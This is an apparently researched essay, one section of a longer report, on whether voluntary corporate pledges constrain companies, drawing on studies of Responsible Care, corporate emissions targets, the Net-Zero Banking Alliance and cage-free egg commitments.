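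Repeated dealings can also make a company honest, because it may lose trust later if it lies today. In another invented example, customers' trust is worth $20 million a year to a firm, being careful costs $8 million a year, and the firm values next year's dollar at 90 cents today. A firm that stays careful earns $12 million a year, worth $120 million today. A careless firm earns $20 million a year until customers find out, and nothing afterwards. Its earnings are worth $114 million today if customers find out after eight years and almost $123 million if they take nine, so honesty is more profitable only if customers find out within eight years.

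Reputation protects the public only if customers learn the truth soon enough, and they may not when the danger is a rare accident. It also fails if a single decision is worth more to the company than all the trust it could lose. For example, a company that expected one product launch to give it a permanent lead might reasonably accept the damage to its reputation.

### Heading off a law

A pledge can also influence voters and lawmakers. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled how companies use voluntary pollution cuts to pre-empt regulation. In their model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut. Consumers see this and decide whether to spend the time and money to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule.

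A simplified example shows why the companies might volunteer anything. Suppose a strict law would be worth $10 million to consumers, and winning it would cost them $6 million. They would campaign for it because they would gain $4 million. But if the companies volunteer cuts worth slightly more than $4 million to consumers, the law would add less than $6 million, and the campaign would no longer be worth its cost. The companies avoid the strict law, and consumers do slightly better than if they had campaigned and won.

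The cost of campaigning determines how much companies have to offer. If a campaign cost consumers $12 million, they would never start one, so the companies would not have to offer anything. The companies would have to volunteer cuts worth more than $9 million to consumers if a campaign cost only $1 million, and they might prefer to fight the law.

Maxwell and colleagues found some support for their theory in American data. Releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although the government did not regulate them. The researchers used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and releases were lower in states where membership was higher. But the federal government began to require public disclosure of toxic releases in 1987, so some companies may have been responding to embarrassment as well as the threat of regulation.

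These companies acted on their promises. Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary cuts are binding, for instance because a company builds them into its equipment, and the good result for consumers depends on this assumption. If a company could announce cuts, wait for the campaign for a law to end and then drop them, consumers would get neither the cuts nor the law. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, likewise note that the benefits of self-regulation depend on the initiative being genuine.

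Fairly modest programmes can reduce demand for a law. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), voters, activists and government officials all became less inclined to seek strict regulation after learning of modest voluntary environmental programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which suggests that a joint pledge by leading companies could weaken demand for a law more than separate pledges would. However, the experiments measured attitudes and did not show that any particular law failed because of a pledge.

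Legal scholars have made a broader version of this argument. Kovvali (2023), in *Stark choices for corporate reform*, cites Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, who consider corporate pledges to serve workers, customers and communities "counterproductive" because they deflect pressure for government measures. Officials may not mind the reduced pressure. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) argue in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* that policymakers often promote rituals without expecting organisations to take them seriously. In that case, a government could use a company's pledge to claim progress, and neither would have much reason to check whether the company kept it.

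However, a pledge can displace a law only if that law would otherwise have passed. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out an environmental tax. In such cases, a weak pledge may be better than no policy.

A pledge can also serve as a template for a law and make it harder for companies to call the requirement impossible. Dana and Nadler consider both the hypothesis that corporate action reduces public support for legislation and the hypothesis that it increases support. The order of events in California fits the idea that pledges can help legislation, since AI companies were voluntarily publishing frontier safety frameworks before Senate Bill 53 made them compulsory for large developers.

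But a law copied from a company's pledge might enforce that pledge while taking the place of a stricter law. Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful organisations try to turn their own procedures into rules for everyone, and gave the example of carmakers influencing the legal standards for cars. To find out whether a pledge had weakened the law, a researcher would have to compare the law with what legislators would otherwise have passed, and that is usually a matter of judgement.

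### Keep, break or rewrite

Once a promise comes due, a company can keep it, break it or openly rewrite it. If the company cares only about cost, it will keep the promise only when two conditions hold:

- cost of keeping < chance of detection × loss if caught
- cost of keeping < cost of revision

Suppose a company has promised to delay a product if it fails a safety test. The product fails, and a delay would cost $300 million. If the company secretly broke its promise, it would have a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing $400 million, for an expected cost of $200 million. Openly rewriting the promise would cost $50 million, so the company would rewrite it. The table shows how different figures would change that decision, with all costs in millions of dollars.

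| Change from the starting case | Keep | Break | Rewrite | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 200 | 50 | Rewrite |
| Delay costs only $40 million | 40 | 200 | 50 | Keep |
| Chance of detection rises to 100% | 300 | 400 | 50 | Rewrite |
| Chance of detection falls to 10% | 300 | 40 | 50 | Break |
| Loss if caught rises to $1 billion | 300 | 500 | 50 | Rewrite |
| Revision costs $350 million | 300 | 200 | 350 | Break |
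| Revision costs $350 million and chance of detection is 90% | 300 | 360 | 350 | Keep |

In this example, even if every violation were detected, the company could still rewrite the promise at little loss to itself. If rewriting it did the company more harm, the company would do better to break the promise and hope that nobody noticed. A promise that is burdensome to keep survives only if rewriting it and breaking it would each leave the company worse off than keeping it.

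A promise also costs a company little to make if it can be rewritten at low cost. Suppose a company promises to delay a product if it fails its test. The delay would cost $300 million, but rewriting the promise would cost $50 million. If the company sees a 10 percent chance of failure when it makes the promise, and expects to rewrite it in that case, the promise has an expected cost of only $5 million. The company could gain more than that in goodwill, which would make the promise worthwhile even if it never intended to delay the product.

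The inequality leaves out much. Managers can only guess at these figures, and some will keep a promise because they think it right, which in effect makes keeping it less of a burden. A company may also keep part of a promise. Still, the inequality helps show where optimists and sceptics disagree. Optimists expect staff and campaigners to make breaches easier to detect and retreat more embarrassing, so that both become more damaging to the company over time. Sceptics expect companies to limit that damage through vague wording, restricted inspection and generous terms for revision, while competition makes the promise more burdensome to keep.

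### How to tell the two views apart

Both views predict that a company's conduct will at first fall short of its words, so that gap doesn't show which view is right. The company's attitude to inspection is more revealing. A company that uses its policy as a shield should resist outside checks and report its efforts instead of its results, while one working towards its promise should be more willing to publish intermediate steps, including failures. A company can have honest reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a dangerous test result from criminals, but these would not explain refusing to show the result to a trusted auditor.

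If companies face no penalty for making a false promise, careful and careless companies will sign alike, and signing will not predict later conduct. If the companies that signed were already safer, penalties for false claims may have kept careless companies from signing. Only greater improvement among signers than among other companies after signing would suggest that the promise had become binding.

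Political changes can also test whether companies make promises to prevent a law. If they do, the promises should multiply when a law looks likely and weaken once the threat has passed. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) draws a related distinction in its model of boycotts, where firms regulate themselves to pre-empt public regulation only when there is a regulator. Pre-emption alone would not easily explain why a company kept paying for its safeguards after a bill had failed, though the company might still fear a future bill or its customers.

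The most useful evidence from inside the company would be a decision in which safety and profit conflicted. If decoupling has occurred, we would expect the safety staff to write their report and the people who choose the release date to ignore it.

A lack of early progress would not refute the bait-and-switch model, because the model predicts improvement only after scrutiny increases. Strong evidence against it would be a company that did nothing even though its conduct was clearly visible and it had the means to act. Even if conduct did improve, the changes might not make the product safer, a problem called means-ends decoupling, so a researcher would need separate evidence of safety.

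## Do companies that talk more about responsibility go on to do more?

If public promises can come to bind the companies that make them, companies that talk more about responsibility should later do more about it. Researchers test this by measuring how much companies say about responsibility in reports or speeches, then checking what they do afterwards. Most of these studies are about the environment, where figures for emissions and pollution exist. Their results range from a clear link between talk and later action to no link.

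### More talk, up to a point

The optimists' best support comes from *Talk, but don't talk too much* (Reppmann, Maibaum and colleagues, 2025). The study compared a text-based measure of how much 820 American companies talked about sustainability over 15 years with separate data on what the companies did. Companies that talked more went on to do more, but only up to a point, after which more talk went with less action.

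As an invented example of such a curve, suppose that a company's later action equals 6 × talk − 0.5 × talk². Companies with talk scores of 2, 6 and 10 then have action scores of 10, 18 and 10. Action peaks at a talk score of 6, the turning point. If nearly all companies score below 6, more talk predicts more action for almost all of them. If most score above 6, more talk usually predicts less action. The curve's shape alone therefore does not show whether companies in general talk too much or too little.

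Reppmann and colleagues also found that the curve was more pronounced when outsiders monitored a company closely. At closely monitored companies, moderate talk was associated with a larger rise in action, as the optimists would expect, but heavy talk was associated with a steeper decline. A company that has already said a lot while critics were watching might put its effort into defending what it said. Its employees might also have stopped listening, as in the vicious circle that Winkler and colleagues describe.

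*Climate Talk in Earnings Calls* (2024) suggests how monitoring might work. It covers the earnings calls of 6,696 American companies, where managers present results to investors and take questions from financial analysts. When executives talked more about climate, analysts asked more about it, and companies' environmental performance improved in the year after analysts asked. Talk may have attracted scrutiny that led to action, but analysts may also ask because they have heard that a company is about to change.

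The order of events in the 820-company study is harder for sceptics to explain. Talk first led to symbolic steps, such as a new sustainability committee, and these later turned into substantive ones, such as a cleaner factory. Brunsson would have expected the committee to relieve the pressure and end the matter. But a company that already planned to clean up its factories might also start by setting up a committee.

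### Some kinds of talk predict more than others

Coen, Herman and Pegram (2022), in *Are corporate climate efforts genuine?*, found much weaker support for the optimists. They used software to analyse 725 corporate sustainability reports and tested whether the talk in them predicted changes in greenhouse gas emissions over ten years. They judged some climate commitments to be genuine and many to be "little more than 'greenwashing'". Talk about operational improvements predicted better climate performance, which surprised them, while reactive strategies were associated with poor performance.

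Coen and colleagues blame the empty commitments on companies that set out to mislead, but reports and emissions figures cannot establish intent, since a company may sincerely promise cuts and then fail to make them. The result for operational improvements is also weaker evidence than it looks that promises lead to action. A company that writes about replacing its boilers has probably already ordered the new ones, so the promise may not have influenced the decision.

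Chava, Du and Malakar (2021), in *Do Managers Walk the Talk on Environmental and Social Issues?*, found a similar pattern in the earnings calls of American companies from 2007 to 2019. They counted environmental and social phrases and compared them with pollution data from the Environmental Protection Agency. When a company's discussion of these topics rose by 10 percent, its total pollution was 0.99 percent lower, or 25,720 pounds for the average company. More environmental talk was also associated with more changes to operating practices, but not, overall, with improvements to production processes.

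Chava and colleagues found some sign of lower pollution in the year after the call, but the link faded after that. This timing does not fit the idea that a promise slowly becomes binding as staff and campaigners turn it into a standard, because its effect should then grow over the years. Chava and colleagues also found that companies with more environmental talk received more green patents over the next one to three years, but the research behind a patent usually starts long before the patent office grants it.

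*Executive presentations and environmental action in polluting industries* (Kim, Jiang and Greiner, 2025) examined 1,456 presentations that executives gave at investor conferences. It found that environmental talk was only "marginally" associated with more environmental action. The strength of the link varied with how much the executives used concrete figures, but not with how much they used concrete stories. Listeners may therefore learn more about a company's environmental action from the figures its executives give than from their stories.

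### Scripted remarks and unscripted answers

How much a company discusses climate change depends partly on its business, since an oil company can hardly avoid the subject and a software company can easily ignore it. *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2022) therefore estimates how much climate talk to expect from a company given its characteristics, and examines the talk beyond that amount. In the March 2026 revision, which covers 4,921 companies around the world from 2002 to 2024, this extra talk predicted later cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. The cuts took longer in industries such as energy, where they are difficult.

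The result was narrower in earlier versions of the paper. In Wagner and colleagues' 2022 version, the link was strongest for emissions from the electricity and other energy that companies buy, which a company can often reduce by changing its supplier without altering its own operations. In Dzielinski and colleagues' 2024 version, climate talk did not predict emission cuts in the United States.

The 2024 version also found that after the Paris climate agreement of 2015, managers' answers to questions still predicted changes in emissions, but their prepared remarks no longer did. Unscripted answers were also the best predictor in the 2026 revision. This fits poorly with the theory that public promises bind companies. Prepared remarks are much closer to an official commitment, because managers choose the wording in advance and critics can hold the company to it. If the words themselves changed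 what companies did, prepared remarks should predict at least as well as answers. An unscripted answer is more likely to reveal plans the manager already knows about.

However, investors took the extra talk seriously. Share prices tended to fall after it, especially when it came in energy companies' prepared remarks. Dzieliński and colleagues think investors thought these remarks meant expensive changes were coming. Investors may also have learned of a climate problem that would have cost the company money whatever it said.

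### Comparing a company with itself

Companies that talk more about responsibility may also differ in other ways. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a study of 828 American companies, found that larger companies and those with higher emissions disclosed more climate commitments. Such companies also face more public pressure and have more emissions to cut, so they might make larger cuts even if their commitments had no effect.

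Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each company with itself in other years. Suppose that company X mentions climate 20 times in each call and cuts its emissions by 4 percent a year, while company Y mentions it 5 times and cuts them by 1 percent. Between the two companies, more talk seems to go with more action. But if X later doubles its mentions and still cuts emissions by 4 percent a year, the extra talk has made no visible difference.

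Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026), in *Measuring climate credibility?*, made this kind of comparison for public companies between 2010 and 2021 and found no link between climate talk and later emissions. A typical increase in prepared climate talk was associated with emissions growth about 0.4 percentage points higher the next year, but the margin of error included a small fall. They also found no link over two or three years, or, unlike Dzieliński and colleagues, for managers' answers.

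The paper is mainly about how companies borrow, and its results on debt depend heavily on the method of comparison. When Chortareas and colleagues compared companies within the same industry, those whose emissions grew faster relative to their earlier climate talk seemed to rely less on bank loans. The relationship was about four-fifths smaller when they compared each company with itself over time.

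Still, they could have missed a modest effect of talk on emissions. They counted climate phrases without distinguishing promises to cut emissions from remarks about flood damage. In 3,929 of 16,258 yearly company records, total emissions were exactly the same as the year before, so some figures may be old ones carried forward. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether specific, checkable promises affect emissions.

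### Did the talk cause the action?

Even a strong link between talk and later action may not mean that the talk constrained anyone, since managers may have decided to act before they spoke. If a company orders solar panels in January, announces a climate goal in March and then installs the panels, the goal will seem to have led to the installation.

Ratings create a different problem, because rating agencies often rely on what companies publish. If two factories pollute equally, the one with a published climate policy may get the better score. A study that used such scores to measure action would partly be comparing companies' statements with other statements by the same companies.

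Talk and action may also have the same cause. *Walking the talk?* (Grenestam, 2022) documented that between 2013 and 2019, emissions took up a growing share of the annual reports of 141 large companies covered by the European Union's emissions trading system. That system makes companies pay for the right to pollute, so it could prompt them both to discuss emissions and to cut them.

A chief executive's concern for the environment can also be the shared cause of a company's words and actions. Alshorman, Abweny and Ahmed (2026), in *Does the CEO's Attention Affect How Well the Firm Performs Environmentally?*, counted environmental words in the annual letters that chief executives of 75 large British-listed companies wrote to shareholders from 2011 to 2019. Environmental performance tended to be better when the letters contained more of these words, both in the same year and later. But Alshorman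 and colleagues treat the letters as a sign of what the chief executive pays attention to, and argue that attentive executives direct more money and effort to the environment. If they are right, a company might have done just as much if its chief executive had cared equally but written about something else.

No single design deals with all of these problems.

| Design | What it helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
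|---|---|---|
| Measure talk in one year and action in a later one | Companies describing what they have just done | Plans that managers made before they spoke |
| Use pollution or emissions figures instead of ratings | Better scores for disclosure alone | Estimated figures, or cuts that come from selling a factory |
| Compare each company with itself | Lasting differences, such as industry or culture | Changes inside the company, such as a new chief executive |
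| Compare companies in the same industry and year | Laws and prices that affect the whole industry equally | Pressure on one company in particular |
| Use an outside event that makes companies talk more | Talk that merely reflects existing plans | Other effects of the same event |
| Follow decisions inside one company | Uncertainty about when managers decided, and why | Whether other companies behave the same way |

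*Walking the Walk or Just Talking the Talk?* used an outside event of this kind, extreme weather, to study companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges between 2012 and 2022. After extreme weather, companies talked more about climate but did not take matching steps to adapt to it. Companies' plans to improve do not determine when extreme weather happens, so the extra talk is unlikely to reflect earlier plans. If talk readily led to action, some adaptation should have followed. This favours the sceptics, though storm damage may also have used up money companies would otherwise have spent on adapting.

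### Following one company for years

Unlike word counts, case studies can show how a promise spread through a company. Koep (2017), in *Tensions in Aspirational CSR Communication*, traced how the food company Nestlé described its goals and achievements in reports from 2002 to 2016, and interviewed Nestlé managers and people at campaign groups.

At first, Nestlé wrote almost entirely about what it had already done. Its 2002 report contained a single aspiration, that the company "seeks to be a true partner in sustainable development". From 2006, it set more goals, such as one in 2008 to have all its factories certified to an international environmental standard by 2010. From 2013, after outside groups asked for more, it regularly published commitments with numbers and longer deadlines.

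One manager told Koep that each part of the business had to break these commitments down into its own tasks and "put a budget behind it". This is close to what the optimists predict, since a public goal led to a requirement to budget for it. A campaigner described using the reports to look for gaps between what Nestlé said and what it did, and said Nestlé had responded to specific demands.

But outside pressure came before the boldest promises. In 2010, Greenpeace attacked Nestlé over the palm oil in its KitKat bars, and another campaigner recalled that the shock had made the company easier to deal with. The campaign may have caused both the new commitments and whatever Nestlé did about them. An operations manager also said his rule was to act first and talk afterwards. Koep's evidence consists of Nestlé's own reports and people's recollections, so it shows much more about how the promises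 changed than about whether farms and factories did. Nestlé also ranked highly for social responsibility when Koep chose it, and a company with a worse record might have treated its promises differently.

Penttilä (2020), in *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, followed one organisation through two decades of strategy reviews, held every two years. Aspirations about responsibility entered its official strategy through discussions with outside groups. In later reviews, the organisation developed these aspirations in more detail and extended them to new areas of business, and it evaluated them in subsequent communications. This suggests that such aspirations are not always forgotten once they have impressed their audience. It does not establish that they changed what the organisation did, since an aspiration can stay in a strategy document for twenty years without guiding decisions if nobody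 has a reason to delete it.

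## What happened when other industries' pledges came due?

Counts of how much companies talk about responsibility mix firm promises with passing remarks. A specific promise is easier to test, especially once its deadline has passed. Researchers and campaigners have followed up on promises about chemical plants, carbon emissions, bank loans and eggs. A study of American factories also examined when promises to obey the law led to better compliance.

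### Chemical companies promise to take care

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes of practice that every member had to accept.

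King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how little the programme required. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. A company could have met the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that fell short, but it had never done so.

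Outsiders could still check the results, because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

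Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests they appeared to improve more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could report a large reduction that its pledge had not caused. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it, which then reduced their pollution. In that case, comparing members with non-members would understate what the programme achieved.

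Another difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to cut joined to get advice, they would have improved slowly even if the advice helped. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this by using reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being measured. For example, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey gives Dow Chemical a reason to join the programme, but does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute less than similar plants elsewhere, membership is a plausible cause.

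They found the opposite. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. In an earlier draft, they had found increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some tests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The method also assumes that Dow would not use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana. If it did, membership would look more effective than it was, so such learning cannot explain the increase.

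The programme did much better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. A second method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies may have more reason to keep a promise about accidents because an explosion wrecks their own plant and injures their own workers, while neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution.

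Critics had long complained that members assessed their own performance, and the association brought in outside auditors. Certification became mandatory in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It found no discernible effect on emissions.

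The design of the audits may explain why. According to a 2013 draft of that study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, but the standard set no limit on emissions. A company could therefore pass its audit without becoming any cleaner, an example of means-ends decoupling. Government rules also covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, which left less for a voluntary promise to add.

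The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still publishes encouraging figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 percent since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits. Without a comparison with non-members, these figures don't show whether the programme made a difference.

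### Targets that disappeared

In 2017 the airline Finnair announced that by 2020 it would lower the carbon intensity of its business by about 17 percent from 2013 levels. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set two new targets instead, for 2025 and 2045.

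Many other companies did something similar. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from businesses. Jiang and colleagues classed a target as "disappeared" if the company had not met it and stopped reporting on it before giving a final result.

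| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

The 88 reported failures almost certainly understate the true number. Some of the companies whose targets disappeared had promised to cut their total emissions by a set percentage. Jiang and colleagues checked these companies' emissions figures and found that 63.2 percent would have missed their targets. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies missed their targets, more than three times the reported number. Only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic does not explain most of them. Some companies, however, may have replaced an old target with a more ambitious one.

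Companies that missed their targets seem to have faced no penalty. Jiang and colleagues found no significant harm to these companies when they examined share prices, trading, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage and environmental ratings. Yet media coverage had become more favourable, and ratings had risen, after companies first announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and later drop it unnoticed, with almost no consequences.

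FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. In the days after headlines reported that they had missed their targets, their share prices fell by roughly 4 and 6 percent relative to what investors would normally have expected. Both also received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but these cases suggest that outsiders may react if they find out about a missed target. The media covered only three of the companies that missed, and all three had admitted it in their own sustainability reports. When only companies that admit a miss get bad publicity, others have a reason not to report theirs.

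That companies met 61 percent of their targets is also weak evidence that the targets constrained them. Companies reported their own progress, and some may have chosen targets they already expected to reach. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in emissions cuts between companies that met their targets and companies whose targets disappeared. We would expect a clearer gap if keeping a target in view strongly influenced conduct.

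Targets disappeared most often in the energy industry, where emissions are hard to cut. Only two energy companies reported missing a target, but 39 percent of the industry's targets disappeared. Companies that received more media coverage about greenhouse gases met their targets more often and dropped fewer of them. This may be because scrutiny helps, or because companies with good results attract more coverage.

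Investors may be able to recognise a serious target when a company announces it. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), the same three researchers examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards, and fell further when the announcement was more credible. Companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more. Investors apparently expected these targets to cost money, which suggests the targets were not empty promises. But the targets may not have caused the cuts, because investors may simply have spotted the companies that already meant to act.

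### The banks' alliance breaks up

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with United Nations backing. Its members promised that by 2050 their loans and investments would be consistent with net-zero emissions, meaning that removals would balance any greenhouse gases still released. Each bank had 18 months after joining to set targets for 2030 or sooner. Banks reported their own progress, and the alliance could remove a member that failed to report. It was not clear that a bank would face any penalty for reporting that it had missed its target.

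A bank could keep this promise by lending less to polluters or by pressing its borrowers to pollute less. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested for both using the European Central Bank's confidential records, which cover nearly all corporate lending in the euro area. It compared members with other banks, since lending to polluters might have fallen even without the pledge.

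Sastry and colleagues found no sign that member banks reduced lending to the industries they had targeted for emissions cuts. Their estimates ruled out a reduction larger than 2.6 percent relative to other banks. Members also did not increase lending to renewable power projects any faster, and companies that borrowed from them were no more likely to set climate targets or cut their emissions. However, the banks' own environmental and social ratings improved substantially after they joined.

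Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments*, reached a similar conclusion about three other climate initiatives. They studied syndicated loans (loans made jointly by several banks) from 59 banking groups between 2015 and 2022. Banks in general shifted their lending away from high-emitting industries, but signing an initiative made no robust difference. Their data could not show whether a bank had switched from a dirty steelmaker to a cleaner one.

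Research on individual borrowers provides some evidence that pledges affect lending. Hale and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kacperczyk and Peydró, which found that banks with climate commitments moved their lending from high-emitting companies to low-emitting ones. The banks kept their pledges, but the high-emitting companies that lost funding did not become cleaner. They invested less and did not become more efficient.

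This research counts against the view that a public pledge soon starts to change conduct. It does not show that the alliance's members broke their promises, because their main targets were not due until 2030, and a bank could have planned to make most of its cuts near the end of the decade.

The alliance did not last long enough to test the later targets. In 2022, some American banks threatened to leave over a related United Nations campaign's strict rules for phasing out fossil fuels. Banks began leaving in earnest after Donald Trump won the presidential election in late 2024, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law.

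In 2025, the remaining members of the Net Zero Banking Alliance voted "overwhelmingly" to give themselves more flexibility in meeting their climate goals, Holder reported in *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements*. Campaigners quoted in Leasing Life complained that the alliance had given up its commitment to limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and called it a "reputational shield" that had let banks delay action. Despite the looser rules, the alliance announced on 3 October 2025 that its members had voted to stop work immediately. It had about 120 members, down from nearly 150 at its peak, according to Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025).

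Politics may not be the whole explanation. Researchers interviewed more than 80 people at financial institutions, activist groups and oil and gas companies. They argue in Currency News' *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* that the banks "didn't need much of a push", because the alliances had never made much business sense. The bait-and-switch model works only if companies find it hard to leave the standard, but these banks could leave easily and did so alongside one another.

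The end of the alliance did not cancel each bank's own promises. By March 2025, the six big American banks had left. Wells Fargo had also abandoned its own climate goals, but the other five had kept theirs, according to *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* by the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group. The group considers the remaining goals too weak, and they are still untested.

### Eggs, deadlines and public rankings

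Cage-free egg pledges have the best record of the promises considered here. Restaurants, hotels, shops and food manufacturers promised that by a set date they would buy only cage-free eggs. Sarfas's *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* reports that by July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89 percent a year earlier. The figure covers 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

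These numbers come from campaigners at the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 84 animal protection groups. The Humane League, which Sarfas was writing for, founded the coalition. The coalition tracks the deadlines, asks companies to report their progress and publishes the results by name. Its October 2025 report listed companies that were honouring worldwide pledges as "Early Birds" and those that were stalling or hiding their progress as "Bad Eggs". Because of this tracking, a hotel chain could not let its egg pledge lapse as quietly as Finnair let its emissions target lapse.

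The coalition has an interest in showing that its campaigns work, but it also needs to identify the companies that have failed so that it can pressure them. The larger problem is that the 92 percent figure counts a small café chain and a multinational equally, so it would overstate the benefit to hens if the biggest buyers were the slowest. It also leaves out many pledges, because it includes only those with public deadlines of 2024 or earlier. In 2023 the Open Wing Alliance counted almost 2,500 pledges in all, more than twice the number in the 2025 calculation.

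Companies can also fulfil a cage-free pledge partly through credits, which support cage-free production elsewhere when a company cannot get the eggs itself. The Open Wing Alliance applauded Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, for reaching "100%" worldwide, but in Asia 38 percent of that total came from credits. The company disclosed this, and the credits may help hens just as much, but a customer who read only the headline might think the company had bought only cage-free eggs.

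Some companies would probably have switched to cage-free eggs without a pledge. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* points out that ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and that the European Union has banned the barest cages since 2012. It cautions that such laws, rather than campaigns, may explain some of the rise in pledges. The laws could also explain why some companies kept their pledges. Comparing companies in places with and without cage laws would help separate the effect of the laws from that of the pledges, as would comparing companies that pledged with similar ones that never did.

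The wider egg market has also changed. In 2025, 45.7 percent of America's laying hens lived in cage-free housing, according to Food Processing. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026) puts the share at 48 percent in May 2026, up from 10 percent a decade earlier. Hens had to move into different buildings, so the change went beyond what companies said. The pledges, laws and campaigns probably all contributed, but nobody has established how much each did.

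### Factories that promised to police themselves

Some companies in the United States promise to look for their own breaches of environmental law and report them to the regulator. In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when such promises led to better compliance, using 1993 to 2003 data on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution.

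Facilities were more likely to follow through on their pledges when regulators heavily inspected both them and their competitors. Inspection of competitors matters because a company that spends money on compliance is at a disadvantage if its rivals can cheat. Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the pledge without an explicit threat of penalties. A company that makes a pledge under threat may only want the threat to go away, even though the threat also gives it a reason to behave.

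Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, a strategy+business summary of an earlier paper by Toffel and Short, draws the same distinction between companies with good and bad records. This is discouraging, because the companies with bad records most need to change. Similarly, Responsible Care attracted the heavier polluters and did not make them improve faster.

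Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. One objection to their results is that a company that volunteers when nobody is threatening it may already have decided to obey the law.

### Which features went with kept promises?

The cases differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| Promise | Deadline | How easy to measure | Outside monitoring | Penalty for failure | Cost of keeping it | Result |
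|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None for cutting pollution | Vague codes, but public pollution data | Audits from 2005, of management systems | Expulsion, but King and Lenox found no case of it | Varied by plant | No faster cuts in pollution, but fewer accidents |
| Emissions targets for 2020 | 2020 | Numerical, but companies reported their own results | Very little | None that researchers could detect on average | Probably highest in heavy industry | 61% met, 9% missed, 31% disappeared |
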